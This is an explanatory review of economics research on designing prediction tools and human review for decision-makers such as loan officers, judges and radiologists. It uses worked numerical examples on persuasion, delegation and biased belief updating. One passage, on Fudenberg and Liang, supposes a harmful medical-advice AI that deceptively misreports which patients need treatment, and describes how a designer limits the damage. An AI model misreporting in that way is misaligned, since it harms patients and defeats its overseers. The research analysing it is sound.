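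The method works whenever some recommendation leads the judge to the ideal decision. It fails if, for example, the ideal decision is 0.8 and he refuses to go above 0.6 for a certain kind of defendant, whatever the recommendation.

Unlike the officer who sees "good" and "poor", this judge takes a false number at face value. Xu and Dean also work out what happens if he learns that the numbers are adjusted. Suppose he wants to double the odds in every case, so that he treats a probability of 0.5 as 0.67. The algorithm compensates by showing him 0.33. Once he realises that 0.33 means 0.5, he goes back to acting on 0.67. The algorithm then shows him 0.2, and later 0.11. If this continues, nearly every recommendation ends up close to zero and gives him almost no information.

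When both sides anticipate each other from the start, the algorithm's report can credibly convey only which interval the true value lies in. The closer the algorithm's aims are to the judge's, the finer the intervals can be. With extreme disagreement there is only one interval, so the judge learns nothing. This result comes from Crawford and Sobel's older model of "cheap talk", in which the sender can't commit to a rule. Coarse categories appear in both theories. A sender who can commit chooses them because they work in her favour, while one who can't commit has to use them because the receiver would not believe anything more precise.

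Xu and Dean worry that secret steering would leave the judge accountable for decisions that the designer had really made.

### Limiting options instead of information

The bank could instead let the officer see everything and restrict what she may do. Economists call this the *delegation* problem. In the loan examples, requiring her to approve everyone above 0.5 would work as well as merging the scores, though it amounts to automating those decisions. The two approaches differ more when decisions involve more than approving or rejecting. Researchers studied them separately for years.

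Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2025) prove in *Persuasion Meets Delegation* that the two problems are equivalent under certain conditions. To illustrate the idea behind their proof, suppose the bank doesn't know how cautious each officer is. It could let each officer choose a cutoff score of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, or choose to approve everyone or no one. Or it could let her decide freely but tell her only which of the four score bands separated by these three cutoffs an applicant falls in.

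Suppose an officer has a threshold of 0.72 and applicants are evenly spread over the scores. If she sees only bands, she denies applicants in the band from 0.6 to 0.8, who average 0.7, and approves those in the band above. If she has to choose a cutoff instead, she prefers 0.8 to 0.6 because the lower cutoff would add the same applicants she denied under the bands. Since her decisions are the same either way, the bank can use the same list of numbers as permitted cutoffs or as band boundaries, and the best list for one purpose is also the best for the other.

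The theorem assumes that better news about the state moves the agent towards higher decisions and never back to lower ones. It also covers only rules under which better states never lead to lower decisions, although Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk show that this second restriction is unnecessary when the payoffs have a linear form. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) notes that Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack proved a slightly different equivalence in 2021.

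The two methods are equivalent only in the sense that the proof turns each delegation problem into a persuasion problem with different payoffs, in which decisions and states swap roles. A designer facing a given person can still get different results from them. An earlier version of the paper, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), gives the example of an agent who wants his decision to match a state that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If he learns only whether the state is above 1/3, he chooses the midpoint of the remaining range, which is 1/6 or 2/3. If he knows the state but may choose only 1/6 or 2/3, he picks whichever is closer and switches at 5/12. So when the state is between 1/3 and 5/12, he chooses 2/3 under the first method and 1/6 under the second. Researchers can use the theorem to carry solutions from one field to the other, but a bank still has to work out which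 method suits its own officers.

Restricting options can also help the person who chooses. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that shortlists options for someone who sometimes misjudges her own preferences. In the paper's example, Alice has three routes. She picks the best one 90% of the time and mistakes the second-best for the best the other 10%. An assistant that shared her true ranking would show her the top two, and she would make the same mistake just as often. A misaligned assistant that ranks her worst route second shows her the best and the worst, and she always chooses correctly.

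If a decision-maker values only her favourite option, the most helpful assistant agrees with her about the favourite and ranks everything else in reverse. An assistant that ranks her favourite too low always hurts her. Misalignment also hurts her when she is very error-prone, or when the assistant puts two options near the top of her list in the wrong order.

This result does not conflict with the loan examples, because the settings differ. Alice makes mistakes by her own standards, her assistant removes options, and Song and colleagues measure success by her standards. The loan officer makes no mistakes by her own standards, the bank's tool supplies information, and success is measured by the bank's payoff. So the fact that an assistant with odd tastes can be good for Alice gives a bank no reason to want an officer with a different threshold.

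### When the designer does not know the bias

All of these remedies seem to require the designer to know how the decision-maker will react, and a wrong guess can make decisions worse. In the earlier pool, merging the scores of 0.6 and 0.9 raised accuracy from 71% to 77%. But if the officer's threshold is 0.8, the "good" category, at 0.7875, falls just below it, so she denies everyone. Accuracy is then 31%, compared with 71% if she had seen the full scores. A bank that thinks the threshold is either 0.7 or 0.8 should merge the groups only if it puts the chance of 0.8 below about 13%, because merging gains six points if the threshold is 0.7 and loses forty if it is 0.8.

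But the bank can leave itself a safety margin by merging only five sixths of the 0.6 group with the 0.9 group, which raises the category's average to 0.8. An officer with either threshold will then approve the category. Accuracy is 76%, one point lower, but the bank only needs to know that the threshold is no higher than 0.8.

*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) examines how well a sender can do without even a rough estimate of the receiver's preferences. The sender always wants the receiver to say yes, and her regret is the difference between the probability of a yes she could have achieved had she known those preferences and the probability she does achieve. If there are many possible states and she knows nothing about the preferences, no scheme can guarantee a useful limit on this regret. If she knows only which states the receiver likes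 better, she can keep it to at most 1/e, or about 37 percentage points. That limit is large, but it holds even in the worst case. Loan officers' preferences are at least this predictable, since they all prefer applicants who are more likely to repay.

Past decisions can narrow the range further. An officer with no private information who has approved applicants at 0.72 and denied others at 0.68 has roughly revealed her threshold. For a judge who misperceives probabilities, Xu and Dean prove more generally that the algorithm can learn his bias from records of honest recommendations if the records are varied enough and include two people who looked the same to him but received different scores. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) deals with a sender who doesn't know the prior. A prosecutor new to a court, for example, may not know how many defendants are guilty but can see how often judges have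 convicted. The prosecutor then chooses the investigation that does best in the worst case consistent with that record.

These methods assume that the decision-maker's aims are in doubt, but sometimes the problem is the aims of whoever supplies the information. For example, a bank might buy its tool from a company that earns a fee on every approved loan. *Delegated Information Provision* (Bilotta, Carnehl and Preusser, 2026) studies a designer who relies on such a supplier to inform a decision-maker. The designer can't stop the supplier from blurring test results, but can limit which tests are allowed, and always gains from setting some limit.

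Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a designer who doesn't know whether an AI that advises on medical treatment is trying to help or harm. Suppose 40% of patients need a treatment, and the AI sees an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. A helpful AI might identify exactly the patients who need treatment, but a harmful one could report that they are all in the larger group when none of them are, and its report would still match the overall rate of 40%. The designer can limit the damage by giving the AI only attributes that pick out small groups. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1% of patients from the rest, a harmful AI can cause the wrongful treatment of at most that 1%.

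## Required human review: private knowledge against different aims

A bank has a reason to let a loan officer review its decisions if she has private information, even if her aims differ from its own. But she will use that information for her own aims, so the bank has to weigh the benefit of her knowledge against the harm from her bias. Xu analyses this trade-off and proves that, for the designer (here, the bank), mandated review can lead to worse decisions than automation, and an informative prediction tool can lead to worse decisions than no tool.

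### The model

Each case has two possible outcomes, such as repayment and default, and two possible actions, such as approving and denying. The bank first chooses how its algorithm will work. The algorithm then produces one of two predictions, which the bank and the officer both see. The bank either acts on the prediction or hands the case to the officer. If she gets the case, she also has a private signal, such as an interview, which is either good or bad. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and decides.

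The bank and the officer know each other's payoffs. The bank also knows how reliable her interviews are, but not how any particular interview went. The interview's errors are independent of the algorithm's, and no payment depends on what she decides. Xu also limits how informative the algorithm can be, because a bank with a perfect algorithm would never need an officer. Each side's preferred action depends on whether the applicant would repay. If the officer would deny even an applicant who was certain to repay, the bank could get the same decisions by denying everyone automatically.

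As before, the disagreement interval runs from the bank's threshold of 0.5 to the officer's 0.7, and the bank's payoff rises with the share of correct decisions.

### When a review is worth having

Suppose the algorithm gives an applicant a 0.8 chance of repaying. If the bank automates the decision, it approves him and has an 80% chance of being right. The officer would also approve him on the prediction alone, so her review changes the decision only if a bad interview leads her to reject him.

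If the officer's interviews are right 60% of the time, 44 of every 100 applicants with this prediction have a bad interview, and 32 of those 44 would repay. That is a 73% chance of repayment, so she approves them anyway and the review changes nothing.

If her interviews are right 70% of the time, 38 applicants have a bad interview, and 24 of those (63%) would repay. The bank would still approve all 38, but she denies them, and accuracy falls to 70%.

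If her interviews are right 90% of the time, only 26 applicants have a bad interview, and 18 of those would default. She and the bank both want to deny all 26, and accuracy rises to 90%.

| Accuracy of interviews | Chance of repaying after a bad interview | After a good interview | Her decision after a bad interview | Right decisions with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.73 | 0.86 | Approve | 80% |
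| 65% | 0.68 | 0.88 | Deny | 65% |
| 70% | 0.63 | 0.90 | Deny | 70% |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.94 | Deny | 80% |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.97 | Deny | 90% |

Review is harmful when the interviews are right between about 63% and 80% of the time. Once the officer approves after every good interview and denies after every bad one, her decisions are exactly as accurate as her interviews. Xu proves that this holds for any prediction if the two kinds of error are equally costly to the bank and equally common in the interviews.

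Xu shows in Proposition 1 that, for any given prediction, handing over the case strictly improves the designer's payoff if and only if the reviewer's two possible posteriors fall on opposite sides of the disagreement interval, one below both thresholds and the other above both. The interview then changes her decision, and it would have changed the bank's decision in the same way. If both posteriors are above the interval, as with the 60% interviews, she does what the bank would have done without her. If one is inside the interval, as with the 70% interviews, she acts on it against the bank's wishes.

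Corollary 2 is a simpler test that follows from this condition. A reviewer can help only if her two posteriors are further apart than the width of the disagreement interval, which is 0.2 here. At a prediction of 0.8, the posteriors of the officer whose interviews are 60% accurate are only 0.13 apart, so she cannot help. Those of the officer whose interviews are 70% accurate are 0.27 apart, but she still does harm, so passing the test does not show that a reviewer is worth consulting.

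The posteriors are furthest apart when the prediction is 0.5. Even then, interviews that are 60% accurate put them at 0.4 and 0.6, and the gap needs to be more than 0.2. The bank can conclude that this officer's review would not improve its decisions, whatever the algorithm predicts.

### Better-informed reviewers and more biased ones

The bank does worse when the officer's interviews improve from 60% to 70%. At 60%, an unfavorable interview is too weak to change the officer's decision to approve, but at 70% it is enough to make the officer deny an applicant the bank would still want to approve. In Proposition 3, Xu shows that this can happen when the designer and the reviewer would choose the same action on the prediction alone and the reviewer goes from poorly to moderately informed.

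Under mandated review, a bank could therefore lose by training its officers to interview better. In Proposition 4, Xu proves that a designer who can choose between automation and review after seeing each prediction never loses from a better-informed reviewer. When the interviews improve from 60% to 70%, a bank with this choice automates these cases and stays at 80%.

However, Proposition 4 depends on the private signal having only two possible results. Suppose 800 applicants each have a predicted repayment chance of 0.6, and the officer interviews them and divides them into 400 with a 0.3 chance of repaying and 400 with a 0.9 chance. She denies the first group, approves the second and is right in 640 cases, or 80%. Automation would be right in only 60%.

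Now suppose she learns to ask one more question. The answers divide the 400 applicants with good interviews into 300 who are certain to repay and 100 who each have a 0.6 chance of repaying. She denies those 100, although 60 of them would have repaid, and her decisions are correct in 620 cases. The bank still prefers her to automation, but it was better off before she asked the extra question.

Bias has a simpler effect. Xu's Proposition 6 shows that a wider disagreement interval never helps the designer, with or without the option to automate. When the prediction is 0.8 and interviews are 70% accurate, an officer with a threshold of 0.6 would still approve after a bad interview and do no harm, while the officer with a threshold of 0.7 would reject and lower accuracy by ten points. The result compares only biases in the same direction, because one interval has to contain the other, so it cannot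 rank an officer who is too strict against one who is too lenient.

It also applies only when the reviewer's aims change. If a repaid loan becomes worth 45 to the bank instead of 30, the bank's threshold falls to 0.4 and the disagreement interval widens. But the bank is no worse off, because it now earns more on every good loan the officer approves. Xu covers such cases in Proposition 11.

### Requiring a review in every case

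The same officer can be helpful at one prediction and harmful at another. Suppose her interviews are right 80% of the time.

| Prediction | Chance after a bad interview | Chance after a good interview | What the officer does | Right decisions, automation | Right decisions, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 | Denies everyone | 70% | 70% |
| 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.73 | Follows the interview | 60% | 80% |
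| 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.86 | Follows the interview | 60% | 80% |
| 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.96 | Follows the interview | 85% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.99 | Approves everyone | 95% | 95% |

Review helps at predictions between 0.37 and 0.8, hurts between 0.8 and 0.9, and makes no difference elsewhere. In Proposition 9, Xu proves that some harmful range always exists if the two thresholds differ and the reviewer's signal is fallible. A rule that sends every case to the reviewer therefore loses some welfare that a more selective rule would keep.

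The loss from mandated review depends on the predictions. Suppose 900 people apply, and the algorithm gives 700 of them a 0.4 chance of repaying and 200 a 0.85 chance. Full automation is right in 590 cases and mandated review in 720. The best rule, which automates only the 200 approvals and leaves the rest to the officer, is right in 730. Mandated review therefore gets 10 fewer cases right than the best rule, but 130 more than full automation.

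The selective rule is possible only if the designer can decide who handles a case after seeing the prediction. Xu distinguishes this from a one-time choice between a fully automated system and one in which a human decides everything. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that the best rule for fact-checking is a selective one that automates cases in which the AI is confident and leaves the uncertain ones to people.

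*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about delegating decisions to AI systems whose values and beliefs are uncertain. A principal needs almost perfect agreement with an agent to be willing to delegate every possible decision to it. But for a particular kind of decision, an agent with quite different values can still be worth using if it knows sufficiently more than the principal.

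### How a tool can hurt a bank that is free to automate

In the previous section, the bank was harmed when the officer had to decide every application. Xu shows in Propositions 8 and 10 that the bank can suffer the same harm even when it can take back any case.

Suppose 1,300 people apply, half of whom would repay, and the officer's interviews are right 80% of the time. Without a tool, she follows her interviews and is right in 1,040 cases.

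The bank now builds a tool that estimates a 0.3 chance of repaying for 900 applicants and a 0.95 chance for 400. Everyone in the second group gets a loan, whoever decides, and 380 of these approvals are correct. Decisions based on interviews alone would have been correct in 320 of these cases, so the tool adds 60 correct decisions in this group.

In the first group, a good interview raises an applicant's chance of repaying only to 0.63. The bank would approve him, but the officer does not. With the tool, she denies all 900 applicants and is right in 630 cases. If she had followed her interviews, she would have been right in 720. The tool therefore leads to 90 fewer right decisions in this group, and total accuracy falls to 77.7%. The option to automate does not help, because the bank cannot find the good applicants in this group without the interviews and would also deny all 900.

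The bank can fix this by making the low score less discouraging. A good interview brings an applicant exactly to the officer's threshold of 0.7 if the prediction before it was

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.368.

The 0.2 is the chance of a good interview for someone who would default, and the 0.8 is the chance for someone who would repay. As before, the officer approves when she is at her threshold. If the bank picks about 106 of the 400 high scorers at random and gives them the low score, the low group's average chance of repaying rises to 0.368. The officer then follows her interviews for all 1,006 people in that group and is right in 805 cases. She approves the remaining 294 high scorers and is right in about 279 cases. Overall accuracy is 83.4%.

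| Tool | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Scores of 0.3 and 0.95 | 77.7% |
| Scores of 0.368 and 0.95 | 83.4% |
| Scores of 0.3 and 0.95, with an officer who shares the bank's threshold | 84.6% |

Xu's Proposition 8 covers the general case. We compare the bank's best accuracy at the critical prediction, 0.368 in the example, with its best accuracy at the two predictions from the most informative tool. If the critical prediction lies between the other two and its accuracy is above the straight line joining theirs, the bank should withhold some information. Otherwise, the most informative tool is best. In the example, accuracy at the critical prediction is 80% and the line is at 73% there, so the bank should withhold some information.

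With the upper score fixed at 0.95, the full tool is worse than no tool if its lower score is between 0.275 and 0.368. Between about 0.235 and 0.275, it is better than no tool but worse than a blurred version. Below 0.235, the bank should show the full scores, because the low group contains so few good applicants that it is no longer worth blurring the scores to keep the officer acting on good interviews. A lower score above 0.368 is harmless because the officer still acts on a good interview.

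### One-sided information

In the example, the best tool has a high score that is as convincing as the bank can make it and a low score that is deliberately weak. When the share of applicants who would repay is below 0.368 and withholding information is worthwhile, the low score is instead as strong as possible, and the high score indicates only a 0.368 chance of repayment.

A developer who looks only at the tool's own error rates would choose the original. With that version, 42% of the applicants who would repay get the low score, and 3% of those who would default get the high score. Blurring raises the first figure to 57% and lowers the second to just over 2%. If the bank approved only high scorers, the original tool would be right 78% of the time and the blurred one 70%. But when the officer is involved, decisions are more accurate with the blurred tool. Xu concludes that a designer who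 cares about final decisions may want to invest in reducing only one kind of prediction error.

This change leaves some applicants worse off. About 100 of the 106 people moved to the low group would have repaid, and the officer will turn down about 20 of them after misleadingly bad interviews. Those 20 would have got loans under the original tool. Many more good applicants gain, because 216 of the 270 with genuinely low scores now get a loan. Still, the bank would have to explain to the 20 why it hid their high scores from the officer.

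### The older theory of delegation

The delegation problem, in which a principal controls a better-informed agent only by limiting her options, goes back to Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s. In the standard version, described by Ball and Gao (2024) in *Benefiting from Bias*, the principal's ideal decision is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent's ideal is higher by a fixed amount. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the decision and its own ideal.

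Suppose an officer decides what share of the requested amount to lend, and always wants to lend 0.2 more than the bank's ideal. If she is free to choose, the bank's loss is 0.04. If the bank lends everyone a share of 0.5, its average loss is 0.083. Holmström proved that the best rule lets the agent choose freely within an interval, which here means any share up to 0.8. When the bank's ideal is below 0.6, she still lends 0.2 too much. Above that, the cap holds her to 0.8, which is the average of the ideals between 0.6 and 1. The bank's average loss falls to 0.029. A more biased officer gets a lower cap, and with a bias of 0.5 or more, the bank gains nothing from giving her discretion.

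*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) extends this to more general preferences and shows that an interval is still best when the two sides' aims are close enough. As Xu notes, it also finds that a principal may give less discretion to an agent with a greater information advantage, much as in Proposition 3.

When the only actions are approving and denying, a bank can either let the reviewer choose between them or allow just one, which amounts to automation. Holmström's question of how much discretion to give then becomes whether to give any. Xu adds a prediction that the bank can design and that both the bank and the reviewer see.

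Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, study Holmström's model with only a few possible situations. They compare an expert with an "amateur" who has the same bias but cannot tell some of the situations apart. If there are at least four situations, the principal prefers some amateur to the expert at every intermediate level of bias, even though it can choose the best set of permitted decisions for each agent. This is the same effect as in the example of the officer who learned to ask one more question. Limiting an agent's decisions therefore does not always protect the principal from the agent's extra knowledge.

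The agent may also prefer to know less. Anesi and Seidmann give the example of a defence lawyer who avoids asking a client detailed questions because the lawyer would have to report any planned perjury to the court.

In *Optimal Delegation with Information Manipulation* (Lou 2021), the principal can limit both the options and the information available to the agent. In the lending example, the bank could tell the officer only whether the ideal share is above or below 0.5, and let her lend only 0.25 or 0.75. She would choose 0.25 for the lower half and 0.75 for the upper half, as the bank would with the same information and options. The average loss is 0.021, less than with the cap alone. Lou proves that under certain conditions, the best combination of limits on options and information always makes the principal and agent agree in this way. Unlike Xu's designer, Lou's principal cannot see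 the information, so she cannot act on it without the agent.

Banks and employers can also give reviewers partial discretion. In *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel 2019), a firm has applicants' test results, and a manager has her impressions from interviews. The firm limits the share of applicants she may accept at each test result. In some cases it can do this simply by letting her accept any group whose average score is high enough. Under such a rule, a loan officer could approve a low scorer who impressed her if she also approved enough higher scorers to keep the average up. Frankel also works out the best rules for a firm that does not know how much of a manager's judgment is information and how much is bias.

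### How much depends on the assumptions

Xu assumes the designer knows the reviewer's threshold, and the blurred tool relies on this. Suppose the bank sets its low score at 0.368 but the officer's threshold is really 0.75. A good interview raises a low scorer only to 0.7, so she denies everyone in that group. Accuracy is 70%, worse than with the full scores or with no tool. If the bank sets the low score at 0.43, an officer with either threshold follows her interviews, and accuracy is 82%.

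The threshold is harder to infer from past decisions when the officer has private information. Xu describes estimating reviewers' biases and information separately as an important task for future research.

*Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops another common assumption, that the principal knows how likely each situation is, and judges each rule by its worst case. Under the best rule, the principal chooses the list of permitted decisions at random but always includes the same default option. A fixed list would make the agent's decision in each situation predictable, so the principal would bear the full effect of their conflicting aims in the worst situation. A court or bank would likely find it hard to defend a lottery over how much discretion its staff have, so the result is probably more useful as a benchmark than as a policy.

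Proposition 1 also relies on there being only two outcomes. A released defendant might come to court, miss a hearing or commit a violent crime, and two people might disagree about how bad each of these is. A single probability then no longer summarises what they know, and there is no single interval between two thresholds. The proposition's simple test no longer applies, though the basic trade-off between knowledge and bias should remain.

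Xu also assumes that the reviewer correctly combines the prediction with her own evidence. When the prediction is 0.8, the officer whose interviews are right 60% of the time does no harm only if she knows how weak they are. If she believes they are right 80% of the time, as the overconfident officer described earlier does, accuracy falls to 60%.

Payments could remove the conflict. If the bank paid the officer a bonus worth 40 to her for each repaid loan, her gain would rise from 30 to 70, which equals her loss on a default. Her threshold would then fall to 0.5. A bank can offer such a bonus, at a cost, but a court could hardly pay judges according to what defendants do after release.

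Choosing the right agent may work as well as paying her. Senkov studies a principal who initially leans towards one action and an agent who has to gather information. The principal should choose an agent who leans less strongly, because she is less sure what to do and therefore investigates more. This does as well as the best contract, at no extra cost to the principal.

In Xu's model, by contrast, the reviewer's knowledge is fixed and takes her no effort to acquire. Proposition 6 can fail when an agent has to work for her knowledge. Ball and Gao show that a principal sometimes prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. The principal can motivate an agent to investigate by forbidding the decision the agent would make if she learned nothing. If the agent is slightly biased, that decision differs from the principal's favourite, so the principal loses less by forbidding it. Athey, Bryan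 and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, find that a principal who wants a human to make an effort is more likely to let the human decide, even though an AI would choose more in line with the principal's aims.

Propositions 9 and 10 show only that harmful cases exist. Proposition 10 also requires that the reviewer be worth consulting for at least one prediction, a condition Xu leaves out. The officer with 60% interviews is never worth consulting, so a bank that can automate will decide every case itself, and by Good's theorem a better tool cannot hurt it.

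Proposition 9 applies to good and bad reviewers alike, so it does not show whether mandated review is harmful overall. Suppose predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that automation is right 75% of the time. If an officer whose interviews are right 80% of the time reviews every case, accuracy rises to 82.0%, and letting the bank choose who decides each case adds only another half a percentage point. If her interviews are right only 60% of the time, accuracy falls to 72.2%. They would have to be right about 68% of the time for mandated review to match automation.

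Xu suggests that different aims may explain why people assisted by algorithms often do worse than expected. In one study Xu cites, clinicians choosing antidepressants were no more accurate with an algorithm's help than without it, and less accurate than the algorithm alone. The model is consistent with this result, but clinicians who ignored or misread the algorithm would have produced it too. *Discretion in Hiring* covers 15 firms that introduced job tests. Managers who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average, which suggests that they were often biased or mistaken but doesn't show which.

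## Misread evidence: harm when everyone wants the same outcome

A loan officer who wants the same outcome as her bank can still make worse decisions with a better tool if she misreads its output. In this section, she and the bank have the same threshold for approving a loan, so any harm comes from her beliefs. As in the first loan example, the bank gains 20 from a repaid loan and loses 30 on a default, so the threshold is a 0.6 probability of repayment. Half of all applicants would repay, and the officer knows this.

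She *overreacts* if evidence moves her too far from the prior, so that the correct posterior lies between the prior and her own. She *underreacts* if it moves her too little, so that her posterior lies between the prior and the correct one. She shows *correlation neglect* if she treats two overlapping sources as independent and so counts their shared evidence twice. She *underweights algorithmic advice* if she gives the tool's output too little influence relative to her own judgment. A person can make several of these errors at once.

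### Overreaction

Whitmeyer gives an example with the bank's payoffs. Out of 900 applicants, a tool identifies 100 who are certain to default. The other 800 each have a 9/16 chance of repaying, so 450 would repay and 350 would default.

An officer who reads the tool correctly still denies all 900 applications, because 9/16 is about 0.56. If she overreacts and reads 9/16 as 5/8, or 0.625, she approves the 800. The bank then earns 9,000 on the good loans and loses 10,500 on the bad ones, a net loss of 1.67 per application. Without the tool, she would have denied everyone and the bank would have lost nothing.

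The loss has no upper limit. If both stakes were a hundred times larger, her threshold would stay at 0.6 and the bank would lose 167 per application.

Correlation neglect can cause the same harm even when a tool adds no new information. Suppose the officer's interviews are right 56% of the time. After a good interview, an applicant's chance of repaying is 0.56, which is too low for her to approve the loan. The bank then buys a tool that relies on the same facts as her interview and always agrees with it. If she treats the two as independent, she puts the chance at 0.62 after two good results and approves. The true chance is still 0.56, so each of these loans loses 2 on average. Half of all applicants get such a loan, and the bank's payoff falls from 0 to −1 per application.

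### Underreaction

Another officer always moves only half as far from the prior as she should. In Whitmeyer's second example, she has a tool that divides applicants into three equal groups, with chances of repaying of 0, 5/8 and 7/8. She reads these as 1/4, 9/16 and 11/16, so she approves only the top group and misses the middle one, where each loan is worth 1.25 to the bank. Each loan in the top group is worth 13.75, which averages 4.58 over all applications.

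A coarser tool merges the top two groups into one with a 3/4 chance of repaying. She reads 3/4 as 5/8, which is still above the 0.6 cutoff, so she approves two thirds of all applicants at an average gain of 7.5 each. She earns 5 per application, the same as someone who read the evidence correctly would earn with either tool. The detailed tool is therefore worse than the coarser one, though much better than no tool.

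The next table compares this officer with one whose belief moves twice as far from the prior as it should, as in the overreaction example, but never below 0 or above 1. Each tool is more informative than the one above it.

| True chances of repaying | Payoff if she reads correctly | If she doubles the distance from 0.5 | If she halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 9/16 | 0 | −1.67 | 0 |
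| 0 and 3/4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 5/8 and 7/8 | 5 | 5 | 4.58 |

The officer who halves never does worse than the first row. The same is true of underreaction in general, a result Whitmeyer credits to Morris and Shin and to Braghieri. If evidence persuades an underreacting officer to approve someone she would otherwise have denied, her posterior is above 0.6. The correct posterior is further from the prior than hers, so it is above 0.6 too. She therefore changes her decision too rarely, but each change she makes is justified by the evidence. The same argument works with any number of actions.

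Overreaction has no such protection. It can also make a more detailed tool worse than a less detailed one, even when the more detailed tool is still better than none. Suppose a tool sorts applications into three equal groups with chances of 0.10, 0.57 and 0.83. The officer who doubles approves the top two groups. The bank loses money on the middle group and earns 3.33 per application overall. If the tool merged the bottom two groups, she would deny both and the bank would earn 3.83.

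### Misreading as a shifted threshold

With only two actions, misreading the evidence matters only if it changes the true probability at which the officer switches between them. The officer who doubles starts approving at a true probability of 0.55, and the one who halves starts at 0.7. Each acts like an officer who reads the evidence correctly but has that probability as a threshold.

This also explains the asymmetry between overreaction and underreaction. Some tool can be worse than none exactly when the officer's real switching point lies between the prior and the correct threshold. Overreaction moves the switching point towards the prior, and underreaction moves it away. The strict officer discussed earlier read every score correctly, but her threshold of 0.7 lay between the bank's 0.5 and a prior of 0.75, so some tool could be worse than none for her too.

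Underreaction is sure to be safe only if the decision-maker starts from the right prior. The bank in the earlier example gains or loses 30 on each loan, and three quarters of its applicants would repay. Suppose an officer who shares the bank's threshold of 0.5 believes that only 9/16 would. She knows the tool's error rates and updates from her mistaken prior by Bayes' rule. Her estimated odds of repayment are then always 3/7 of the correct odds, so she denies everyone whose true chance of repaying is below 0.7. The tool with scores of 0.6 and 0.9 lowers her accuracy from 75% to 65%, as it did for the strict officer.

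### Why only Bayes' rule is safe

Whitmeyer's main theorem covers people who distort beliefs in a fixed way, meaning that their final belief depends only on the correct posterior and not on which tool produced it. All the officers above who misread a single tool are of this kind. By the theorem, Bayes' rule is the only fixed distortion that guarantees both that a more informative source never lowers the person's true average payoff, whatever decision she faces, and that a strictly more informative source raises it in at least one decision.

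The proof uses the curve of a person's true payoff at each correct posterior, given the action she takes at her distorted one. More information never hurts her if this curve is convex in every decision problem. Suppose she misreads a posterior x as y, and reads posteriors very close to x as slightly different from y. We can then construct a choice between two actions where she is indifferent at y but one action is clearly better at x. A tiny change in the evidence near x makes her switch actions, so her true payoff jumps, which a convex curve can do only at its ends.

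The only remaining errors are those in which she treats a whole range of posteriors as the same belief. She can then never gain from telling apart the cases in that range, so the second property fails.

When there are only two outcomes, one kind of error, which Whitmeyer calls *extreme-belief aversion*, does satisfy the first property. For example, an officer might treat any probability above 0.8 as 0.8 and any below 0.2 as 0.2, but read the rest correctly. Better tools never hurt her. But if a risky type of loan called for a threshold of 0.9, she would never approve one, however good the evidence. Her choices would match those of someone who updates correctly but never considers approval. With three or more outcomes, and setting aside evidence that rules an outcome out completely, the only alternative to Bayes' rule that satisfies the property is to hold the same belief whatever the evidence.

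This strong result shows that an improvement can hurt someone in some decision with some pair of tools. It doesn't imply that a typical improvement hurts a typical person. In the table above, the underreacting officer loses only 0.42 out of 5.

The result also depends on the distortion being the same for every source. Whitmeyer constructs a person who shies away from extreme beliefs less when her source is more accurate. With the tool that is right 70% of the time, she treats a probability of 0.7 as 0.58 and denies the loan. With the tool that is right 80% of the time, she treats 0.8 as 0.68 and approves it. Her rule has both properties even though she misreads both tools.

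A weaker requirement than Whitmeyer's is that a distorted updating rule have some counterpart to Blackwell's theorem, which gives two equivalent descriptions of a better source, one in terms of noise and one in terms of payoffs. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, prove that a fixed distortion has such a counterpart only if it amounts to Bayes' rule on a transformed scale of belief. People who update this way can rank sources consistently, but unless their rule is Bayes' rule itself, their ranking does not guarantee that better information improves their true payoffs.

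### Whose belief measures the gain?

So far we have used the correct posterior to judge whether a loan was worth making. We could use the officer's posterior instead. In the first example, she believes that each of the 800 loans has a 5/8 chance of repayment and is worth 1.25. By her estimate, the tool earns the bank 1.11 per application, but it actually loses 1.67.

Judged by a person's own beliefs, some information is never worse than none, because she changes her action only when she thinks the change is an improvement. But more information can still look worse to her than less. Whitmeyer proves that more information always looks at least as good to her, and sometimes strictly better, only if she distorts every belief by the same scaling and the same shift. The officer who halves meets this condition. Constant overreaction cannot, because stretching every belief away from the prior would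 push some beliefs below 0 or above 1.

The two standards can rank the same tools in opposite orders. The officer who halves values the detailed three-group tool at 1.46 per application and the simple two-group tool at 0.83, so she would ask for the detailed one, but the bank earns more with the simple one. The bank's earnings depend on how many borrowers actually repay, so it should use the correct belief when it compares tools. The officer's own belief helps predict which tool she will like, so a bank that chose its tools by surveying its officers could choose the wrong one.

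### An experiment with radiologists

Real decision-makers rarely see evidence with known probabilities, which makes their errors hard to measure. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with this by asking 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability that patients had various conditions. The cases were 324 past patients of Stanford University's hospital system. Every radiologist saw the chest X-ray. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist also saw an AI's predicted probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

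They used three designs:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, 15 under each of the four conditions.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

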